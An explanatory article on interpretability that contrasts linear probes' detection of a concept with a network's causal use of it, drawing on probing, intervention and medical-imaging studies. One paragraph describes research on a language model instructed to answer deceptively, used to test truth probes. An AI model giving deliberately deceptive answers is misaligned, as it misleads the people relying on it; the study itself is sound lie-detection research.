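# Linear detectability of a concept and a neural network's causal use of it

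## What it means for a network to use a concept

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and scores each label on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "fire engine". To produce these scores, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Suppose the network labels zebras correctly, and a linear classifier, which is a very simple statistical model, can tell from those numbers whether a photograph contains stripes. This does not show that the network uses the stripes to label the animal a zebra. The label may depend instead on the shape of the head or the grassland behind the animal, and the information about stripes may make no difference to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this example in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they set out to measure how sensitive a zebra score is to stripes.

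A concept here is any property of an input that a person can label, such as stripes, a patient's sex, or the truth of a sentence.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network computes in steps called layers. The network receives the photograph as a list of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes on the results. Training sets the weights. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. Every method that follows treats a layer's $m$ activations as a vector, a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. Kim and colleagues write $f_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$ on input $x$.

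The last layer turns activations into *logits*, one raw score per label, and a fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The part of the network after layer $l$ is a function $h_{l,k}$ that takes that layer's activations and returns the logit for label $k$. The *gradient* of this function is a list of $m$ rates, one for each activation, that give how fast the logit rises when that activation alone rises a little. If a layer had only two activations and the gradient of the zebra logit were (3, −2), raising the first activation by 0.01 would raise the logit by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.02. These rates hold only near the activations at which the gradient is computed.

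A *linear classifier* multiplies each activation in $f_l(x)$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and predicts "stripes" when the total $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ is positive. Its boundary in activation space is flat, and the weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that an analyst fits to a network's activations without changing the network. Its weight vector $w$ can serve as a *concept direction*, a vector that represents stripes.

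### Detectability and causal use

A concept is *linearly detectable* at a layer if a linear probe can predict it from the layer's activations, on inputs not used to fit the probe, much better than a suitable baseline. Linear detectability is a correlation between the activations and the concept, and it does not depend on what the network computes after that layer.

A network makes *causal use* of a concept if changing the concept, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. The idea comes from the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. A standard example is the barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings on the storm, so a low reading predicts a storm very well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Finding out what a value causes therefore requires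 setting it, not just observing it.

Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention, and they apply easily to painting the stripes out of a photograph of an animal. The edit alone must determine whether the animal has stripes. The edit must not affect the output by another route, as it would if the network responded to a smudge left by the brush. The choice of which photographs to edit must not depend on anything else that affects the output, so editing only the pictures taken on grassland would break this condition. Other features that affect the output, such as the mane or the legs, must stay the same. Real edits meet these conditions to varying degrees, and much of the argument over particular experiments is about which conditions an edit broke.

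Interventions guard against *confounding*, a misleading association between a concept and an output that arises because the concept occurs together with something else. In almost any collection of photographs, the striped animals will get higher zebra logits than the plain ones, but they will also stand on grassland more often. An analyst cannot tell from the association alone whether the network responds to the stripes or the grassland.

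The definition also leaves the inputs and output unspecified, so a claim that a network uses a concept needs to state which inputs it covers and whether the output is a logit or the final label. The inputs matter because, as Woodward notes, the effect of one cause can depend on the values of the others. Removing the stripes might change the label the network gives a zebra in fog but hardly matter for one in clear profile.

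### The concept in the input and its representation inside

People often confuse two questions about whether a network uses a concept. The first is whether the concept in the input affects the output, which an analyst can test by painting out a zebra's stripes and checking whether the zebra logit falls. The second is whether a particular internal representation of the concept, such as one direction at one layer, mediates that effect. The analyst has to change the activations to answer the second question.

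A concept in the input and the network's representation of it can differ in whether they affect the output. Painting out the stripes may lower the zebra logit even if changing the activations along the probe's direction does not, because the stripes affect the logit through other activations. Conversely, the stripes in the photograph may have no effect, while pushing the activations along the stripe direction raises the logit. Adding a vector to the activations to shift the output is called *steering*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it can alter several features at once or exploit unintended pathways. Two internal routes may also cancel each other, so that each representation affects the output but the input concept has no overall effect.

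Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) make a related distinction in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of methods for explaining which concepts single neurons and whole layers represent. Some of the single-neuron experiments test how changing the input affects a neuron, while others test how changing the neuron affects the output. In one experiment that combines the two, the researchers gave a neuron the value it would have had if the subject of a sentence were plural, left the sentence in the singular, and measured how much the model's prediction of the verb changed.

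The tests in later sections divide as follows.

| Test | What the analyst changes | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nothing | Detectability only |
| Counterfactual inputs and the causal concept effect | The concept in the input | Effect of the input concept |
| Directional derivatives, including TCAV | Nothing; the gradient gives the effect of a very small step in the activations | Effect of a representation, for small changes |
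| Erasure | The activations, so that a linear probe can no longer predict the concept | Effect of a representation |
| Activation patching | The activations, using those from another input | Effect of a representation |
| Steering | The activations, by adding a vector | Effect of a representation |

Researchers choose a direction and check it for correlated concepts before they run the tests on representations, because an effect along that direction is evidence about stripes only if the direction represents stripes.

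### How a detectable concept can go unused

A concept may be detectable because it is a by-product of features that the network computes for another purpose. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. In a numerical version of their example, suppose a network sorts shapes by colour using two features, its colour score is $x_1 + x_2$, and the shape depends on $x_1 - x_2$. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads the shape perfectly. Raising $x_1$ by one and lowering $x_2$ by one changes the probe's reading by two but leaves the colour score unchanged. The network needs both features, but the shape has no influence on its output.

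Their X-ray experiment shows how easily this happens. They took networks with fixed weights, fitted a new last layer to predict patients' self-reported race, and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is chance). On one of their two datasets, the features of a disease-detection network gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. The features of a network trained on everyday photographs rather than X-rays gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. So the result for the disease network is hardly evidence that it had learned anything about race, let alone that it used race to detect disease.

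*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the classical result that, given enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input as closely as one likes. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide already allowed near-perfect linear prediction of the two quantities behind the data. Trained vision models did show more structure than random features would, so random features do not always explain why a concept is linearly detectable, but probe accuracy cannot distinguish the cases where they do from those where they don't.

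In other networks the information is present but later layers never use it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into about 16,000 features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth and by how strongly the gradient linked each to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they ranked features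 on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2 percent for features high on both lists against 8.5 percent for those high only on probe alignment. The probe-only features were therefore not entirely unused, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features affected the answers.

A probe's accuracy also may not show at which layer intervention will have the most effect. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activations of the model Chameleon-7B distinguished the study's tasks at every layer, but intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

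Finally, the probe may detect only a correlate of the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that picks up how common a word is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes for truth that learned some other property, which correlated with truth in the examples used for fitting but stopped doing so in even mildly more general contexts. A probe for stripes could detect high contrast, or it could detect fabric if the photographs in the auditing dataset (the labelled examples on which the analyst fits the probe) came mostly from clothing catalogues.

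This failure shows up when the analyst breaks the correlation. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that produce actions, separates "weak decodability", where a probe works on inputs like those used to fit it, from "strong decodability", where it still works without refitting after the factors behind the concept have changed. A probe for contrast would fail the stronger test. But passing that test doesn't establish that the model uses the concept either. The study treats whether the model acts on the signal as a separate question, which it calls steerability.

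### A concept in use that a linear probe misses

A network's output can also depend entirely on a concept that a linear probe fails to find. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they match. No straight line separates the present cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the absent ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A line can classify at most three of the four correctly. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, sets both weights to zero and does no better than guessing. The next layer can still compute the concept easily. It adds the two activations, adds their negatives, replaces any negative total with zero and sums the results, which gives 2 when the activations match and 0 when they do not.

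*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore warns that a failed linear probe may mean only that a linear probe cannot recover the structure well. Glocker and colleagues, by contrast, regard success at fitting a new last layer as necessary but not sufficient for the network to use the information. This is reasonable for the second-to-last layer, which they tested, because only a weighted sum remains to be computed. It does not hold at earlier layers, because nonlinear steps still follow.

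A more flexible probe would detect the matching pair. But Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex probe may compute the concept itself, or even succeed on noise, so its success is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept. If every kind of probe fails, *Representation in large language models* counts that as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

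### What each mistake costs

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. If ink appears more often on melanomas than on harmless moles in a skin-cancer classifier's training images, the network may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. This is usually called shortcut learning. *RoentMod*, a paper on editing chest X-rays to expose shortcut learning, defines it as reliance on spurious correlations in the training data instead of the actual signs of disease.

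*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct test on a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink. Of the 107 harmless moles, the network correctly classified 84.1 percent as harmless without ink but only 45.8 percent with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. This test is very close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. It shows that ink in the image raises the melanoma score, but not which activations carry the effect. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked pictures, the network correctly classified 97.2 percent of the harmless moles, more than it did on clean skin. Cropping must therefore have removed more than ink, so the comparison between marked and unmarked photographs is more reliable.

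Suppose an auditor runs only a probe, detects ink, and wrongly concludes that the network relies on it. The clinic then withdraws or retrains a sound classifier, patients do without it in the meantime, and nobody looks for the true source of any errors. An auditor could easily have made this mistake with the X-ray networks, because race was detectable and error rates differed between racial groups. When Glocker and colleagues balanced one test set for race, age and frequency of disease, the differences in ruling out disease disappeared, though the networks still did worse on Black patients for fluid around the lungs. The researchers found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but cautioned that their methods could miss a weak link.

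If the auditor wrongly clears a network that relies on ink, the mistake harms patients. In the 2019 test, 41 more people out of 107 would have had a false alarm for cancer. The fault could also stay hidden for a long time, because in a clinic where doctors mark the moles they already suspect, ink is correlated with melanoma, so the network's accuracy looks good.

The auditor should consider these consequences when deciding how much evidence to ask for. If a probe detects ink, that is enough to justify spending an afternoon photographing moles with and without ink, but not enough to justify scrapping the classifier. If a missed shortcut would harm patients, the auditor shouldn't skip the photographs just because a probe fails to detect ink.

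## Testing whether a concept can be read from the activations

Training a linear probe takes only labelled examples, one run of the network on each, and a few seconds of fitting. Deciding what to compare the probe's accuracy with is harder.

### Fitting and scoring the probe

To test whether a layer carries information about stripes, an analyst collects photographs, labels each one striped or plain, runs the network on all of them and stores the activations $f_l(x)$ with the labels. The analyst sets some photographs aside and fits the probe to the rest, usually by logistic regression. This method converts the total $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ into a probability of stripes and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty for large weights. The probe's score is its accuracy on the photographs set aside.

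If pictures of one zebra are in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by recognising that zebra, so all of its pictures should go into the same set. The analyst should also choose the layer and the size of the penalty on data that aren't used for the final score, because the best of thirty layers will look good partly by luck.

The simplest baseline always predicts the majority class. If 80 percent of the photographs are plain, answering "plain" every time scores 80 percent, so a probe that scores 85 percent improves on the baseline by only 5 points.

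A tougher baseline is a probe on the same network before training, when its weights are random. Kutluozen and colleagues ran this comparison on DINOv3, a vision model, using computer-drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that a probe predicts. The trained network reached 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. But when they tuned the probe's regularization penalty for the untrained network instead of fixing it in advance, the score doubled to 0.66. The fixed penalty had lowered the untrained network's score because random features vary less, so a baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it checks.

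They also fitted the reverse regression, predicting the activations from the positions. The positions accounted for 18 percent of the variance in the trained network's activations and 2 percent in the untrained network's. Training had clearly increased this share, but a probe could read the positions very well from a layer where most of the variation was unrelated to them.

### Why separation is easy in many dimensions

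Suppose the layer has 768 activations and the analyst has 200 photographs. To fit the labels exactly, $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ must equal 1 for every striped photograph and −1 for every plain one. This gives 200 linear equations in 769 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are, unless the activation vectors line up in some special way. The analyst could label the photographs by tossing a coin and still separate them perfectly. Even with 1,538 photographs, twice the number of unknowns, a flat boundary can separate the two classes for half of all possible labellings.

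Accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore worthless as evidence. Accuracy on held-out photographs is more informative, because a probe fitted to coin-toss labels will get only about half of them right. The held-out set needs to be large, since guessing on 80 photographs will often score anywhere from 39 to 61 percent.

Held-out data do not rule out memorization when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. This is a serious problem in language, where a few common words make up much of any text. A probe for parts of speech can learn to identify each word from its activations and output the tag that word usually had in training.

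### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could gain this way by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such a *control task* only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 tags.

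| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe is almost as accurate on nonsense tags, so its 97.3 percent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a good deal.

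Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

The control has to match whatever the probe could memorise in the data. For stripes, the analyst could assign each animal a random label and use it for all of that animal's photographs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at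 the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models tested, so they were using more than position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, and the best possible solver just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity contradicted its other tests. Its method, which prompts the language model to do the task, scored 74.5 percent on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by the standard measure, but the most selective by the paper's other tests. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for the control task. This assumption is false because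 activations contain the identity of the word, which determines its tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution about a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy came entirely from what the probe itself learned.

### Description length

Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe's settings, as the table shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the number of bits needed to send the labels instead of the probe's accuracy. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses a probe to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.015 bits at 0.99, one bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

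The *online code* covers that cost without ever sending the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of $t_1$ labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both sides fit the same probe to that block, the sender uses it to compress the next block, both refit on everything sent so far, and so on through all $S$ blocks:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

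Here $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first $i$ blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the concept, the later blocks add almost nothing to the code length, but if the probe has to memorise labels word by word, each new word keeps adding to it.

Description length correctly ranked real tags above random ones in a case where accuracy did not. On ELMo's word embeddings, the layer before any context comes in, a large nonlinear probe scored 93.7 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3 percent on random ones. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on that layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight and description length in none. Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the code grew from 192 to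 294 kilobits. An analyst can measure description length just by refitting an ordinary probe on larger and larger subsets of the data.

### Why none of these controls tests use

Probing an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy any rich set of features would provide. Control tasks and description length reveal memorisation by the probe. None of these methods detects when a probe relies on something correlated with the concept.

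A probe's accuracy, selectivity and description length also can't show whether the network uses the concept, because none of them depends on what the network computes after layer $l$. If all the later layers were replaced with a function that always answers "fire engine", all three scores would stay the same. Testing use requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the concept from the activations and measures how the output changes.

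Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured linear decodability by selectivity. They followed 12 concepts through the training of two language models. At each stage they also measured how strongly the gradient of the prediction error was concentrated in the directions the probe used. For several concepts, probe performance rose and levelled off, while the concentration of the gradient peaked and then declined.

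### Concepts the network never needed

Researchers once commonly treated high probe accuracy as a sign that a model relied on the probed concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference by making a concept useless during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Others saw the same number of pairs, but of mixed tense. The researchers then probed both groups for tense with a small nonlinear probe, which they tested on verbs not used to fit it.

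The training made hardly any difference to probe accuracy. In one architecture, the probe reached 82.8 percent on the past-tense network and 82.9 percent on the other, where chance was 50 percent. Most of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When a network trained on the full data started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even with random embeddings, networks whose task did not require tense encoded it about as well as the rest.

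The rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the reference labels only 89 percent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

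Ravichander and colleagues showed that a network can encode a property its task never required, but they did not show that such a network ignores the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer when given a present-tense one, and finding out would require testing it on present-tense sentences.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the second-to-last layers of disease classifiers for X-ray, eye and skin images contain significant information about patients' age, race and sex. Glocker and colleagues also found race information in their chest X-ray networks, but wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

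### An answer the probe finds and the model does not give

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They fitted a linear probe on questions that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that do not. In all eight models, the probe recovered the answer the story supports with an accuracy of at least 0.969. The models' own answers were far less accurate, scoring between 0.350 and 0.525.

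Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored 0.30 to 0.36 lower than probes fitted to the real labels, which implies that they still scored above 0.6. Shuffled labels should leave them near 0.5, so this baseline is imperfect. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the format of the question partly gave away the label. They therefore rest their claim on a second set of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and correlation. On these better-controlled questions, a 14-billion-parameter model and its probe were both right every time, which confirms that the information is readable but doesn't reproduce the gap. The gap did persist across five rewordings of the original questions, although a probe fitted to one wording averaged only 0.672 on the others.

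The models do sometimes use the information, but whether it reaches the output depends on which output the analyst measures. One model scored 0.263 when asked directly whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. Changing the activations along a single direction had no reliable effect on the yes-or-no answer, but copying in the whole vector from a matched question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers.

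### When the probe fails

In the same experiments, Ding and Zhang fitted the probe without two kinds of question. Its accuracy on one of them dropped to 0.083, while the model still answered every question of that kind correctly. The model must have had the information, but the probe's direction did not generalize to those questions.

A probe can also fail because the analyst chose the wrong label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for a disc's colour reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe cannot combine these two values to get the colour, just as it cannot detect the matching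 pair of activations described earlier.

A linear probe can fail to recover a concept that has its own direction if the layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a condition called *superposition*. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *linear representation*, in which each active concept adds a multiple of its own direction to the activations, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear probe can recover the concept.

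A linear probe can miss a concept that a nonlinear rule detects, even in a layer with only two activations. Suppose concept A adds a multiple of (1, 0), B a multiple of (0, 1) and C a multiple of (1, 1), with only one concept active at a time. At full strength, A gives (1, 0) and B gives (0, 1). C at half strength gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the midpoint of those two, so a linear probe's score there is the average of its scores for A and B. If a probe for C correctly gives A and B negative scores, it must also give half-strength C a negative score and miss it. A nonlinear rule can detect C by checking whether both activations are positive, because only C makes both positive.

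Nonlinear recovery is possible because few concepts are active at once, and it requires far fewer dimensions than linear recovery. For a million concepts of which 100 are active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the first two figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

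A probe that seems accurate may fail when concepts appear in new combinations. If concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in the auditing dataset, the probe can rely on concept 2 and then fail when concept 1 occurs with concept 3. In such simulations with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe scored 0.83 on the new combinations. A method that searches for a small set of active concepts separately for each input scored 0.92, and about 0.97 when the researchers supplied the true directions.

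The problem has looked less serious in real activations so far. On eight text-classification datasets, linear probes on the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6 percent and the search method 95.8. But no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has measured how often probes fail on such combinations in practice. An analyst whose probe fails can relabel the concept, try other layers, or fit a small nonlinear probe alongside a control task to check how much of its accuracy could come from memorisation.

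## Choosing one direction among the many that separate a concept

A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is a concept direction that an analyst obtains from labelled examples. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term, took the direction from the weights of a linear classifier. But many directions separate striped photographs from plain ones equally well, and an analyst can reach opposite conclusions about how stripes affect the output depending on which direction they use.

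### Why separable data leave the direction open

Suppose a layer has two units. Two striped photographs produce activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two plain ones produce (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A classifier with weights (1, $k$) and no bias term labels all four correctly for any $k$ between −2 and 2, so any direction within about 63 degrees of (1, 0) separates the striped photographs from the plain ones. The labels provide no basis for choosing between (1, 1) and (1, −1), since both classify every photograph correctly. But if the zebra logit depends only on the second activation, with gradient (0, 1), a small step along (1, 1) raises the logit and a small step along (1, −1) lowers it.

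The fitting procedure therefore determines the direction. A *support vector machine* (SVM), the usual alternative to logistic regression, picks the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. Sadeghi and Becker point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that, as logistic regression's penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, its boundary on separable data approaches the SVM's. With a very heavy penalty, its direction instead approaches the direction of the line from the average plain photograph to the average striped one.

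The fitted direction also depends on the units of the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that if you multiply one activation by 10, logistic regression without a penalty divides that activation's weight by 10 and makes the same predictions. Weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1), even though the gap between striped and plain photographs in the first activation is now ten times as wide. Rescaling all activations to a common range before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who fit CAVs often skip this step.

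The direction also depends partly on chance. When Pahde and colleagues redrew the same two overlapping clouds of points with different random seeds, the SVM's direction changed. The choice of negative examples also affects the direction. A classifier that separates stripes from random photographs can use any feature that patterned fabrics and animals share, but those features don't help separate stripes from dots.

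### How much a CAV varies from sample to sample

Analysts usually have few photographs of the concept and an almost unlimited supply of random ones to contrast them with. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, work out how much the CAV depends on which random photographs the analyst draws. They keep the concept examples fixed and let $N$, the number of random examples, grow. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV from penalised logistic regression and $\beta_\infty$ is its limit, then under their assumptions $\sqrt{N}(\beta_N - \beta_\infty)$ approaches a normal distribution. The variance of the CAV therefore falls in proportion to $1/N$. The theorem assumes that the CAV converges and establishes only how fast.

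Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 CAVs at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, for models of images, text, tables, and images with text. The variance fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, consistent with the theorem. Subtracting the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computation. The TCAV score, which the next section explains, often did not stabilize as $N$ grew, because it counts the signs of values that are close to zero for some inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging that score over several runs.

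More random photographs won't correct a bad choice of direction, though. The vector $\beta_\infty$ still depends on the penalty, the units and the concept examples. A typical concept in the widely used Broden dataset has about 50 examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept, fitted on different datasets, had low *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

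An analyst can measure this instability by fitting the direction on separate parts of the data and comparing the results. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its texts into halves with different topics. For English texts in one model, the average cosine between the directions from the two halves was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba texts in the same model, they were 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method gave a repeatable direction.

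A low cosine between two probes' weight vectors can also exaggerate how differently the probes classify. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied activations with 8,192 dimensions, fewer than 100 of which carried most of the variation. Two probes can differ widely in the other dimensions and still classify almost identically. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the data predicted how well a probe would do on a new kind of text with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Differences in the low-variance dimensions therefore matter little for detection. They can matter when testing whether the network uses the concept, because the output's gradient may be large in those dimensions, where the data hardly constrain the probes' weights.

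### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they read classifier weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the signal comes from would conclude that both electrodes pick it up, and might operate in the wrong place.

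Haufe and colleagues call the vector (1, −1) a *filter*, because multiplying the data by it extracts the signal. The *pattern*, here (1, 0), gives how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and nobody can separate these two tasks by looking at its weights.

Pahde and colleagues apply the distinction to CAVs. Write $a$ for the activations $f_l(x)$ and $t$ for the concept label. The weights of a linear probe are a filter, since they predict $t$ from $a$. The pattern comes from the reverse regression, which predicts each activation from the label, and its slopes are

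$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

Suppose $t$ is 1 for striped photographs and 0 for plain ones, a share $p$ of the photographs are striped, and the average activations for the two groups are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. Then the covariance of the activations with $t$ is $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and the variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, so the pattern is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference of means. Labels of 1 and −1 give half that vector, which points the same way.

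An analyst can convert a trained probe's filter, its weight vector $w$, into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern for a single probe is proportional to $\Sigma_a w$, where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of $\Sigma_a w$ is the covariance between one activation and the probe's output. Filter and pattern point the same way if, within each class, the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in a trained network.

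In practice, the weight vector and the converted pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared these two vectors and the difference of means for 150 probes on two language models. The converted pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. Its median cosine with the weight vector was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, an angle of more than 70 degrees in both. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

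### An example in which the sign reverses

Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations by 1 on average and leave the second alone, so the pattern is (1, 0). Within each class, both activations follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both respond to the brightness of the photograph. The best separator is the noise's inverse covariance matrix times the shift:

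$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second activation helps predict the noise in the first, though it contains no information about stripes. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first leaves the gap between the classes at 1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The AUC rises from about 0.76 along the pattern to 0.88 along the filter, (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the pattern. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix, as Haufe and colleagues prescribe, gives (0.36, 0) and recovers the pattern's direction.

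Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.5, 1). The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the logit changes for a small step along a direction, and it equals the dot product of the gradient and the direction. It is 0.5 along the pattern and (0.5 − 0.8)/1.28, or −0.23, along the filter scaled to length 1. An analyst would therefore conclude that stripes raise the zebra logit if they used the pattern, but lower it if they used the more accurate filter.

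The pattern gives the right answer here, because putting stripes on an animal moves the activations by (1, 0) on average and so raises the logit by about 0.5. The filter gives the effect of a different change, which also lowers the second activation, and stripes don't do that. This reasoning assumes that the noise is unrelated to stripes. If striped animals also tend to stand on grassland, the difference of means includes the effect of the grassland. The section on correlated concepts discusses this weakness.

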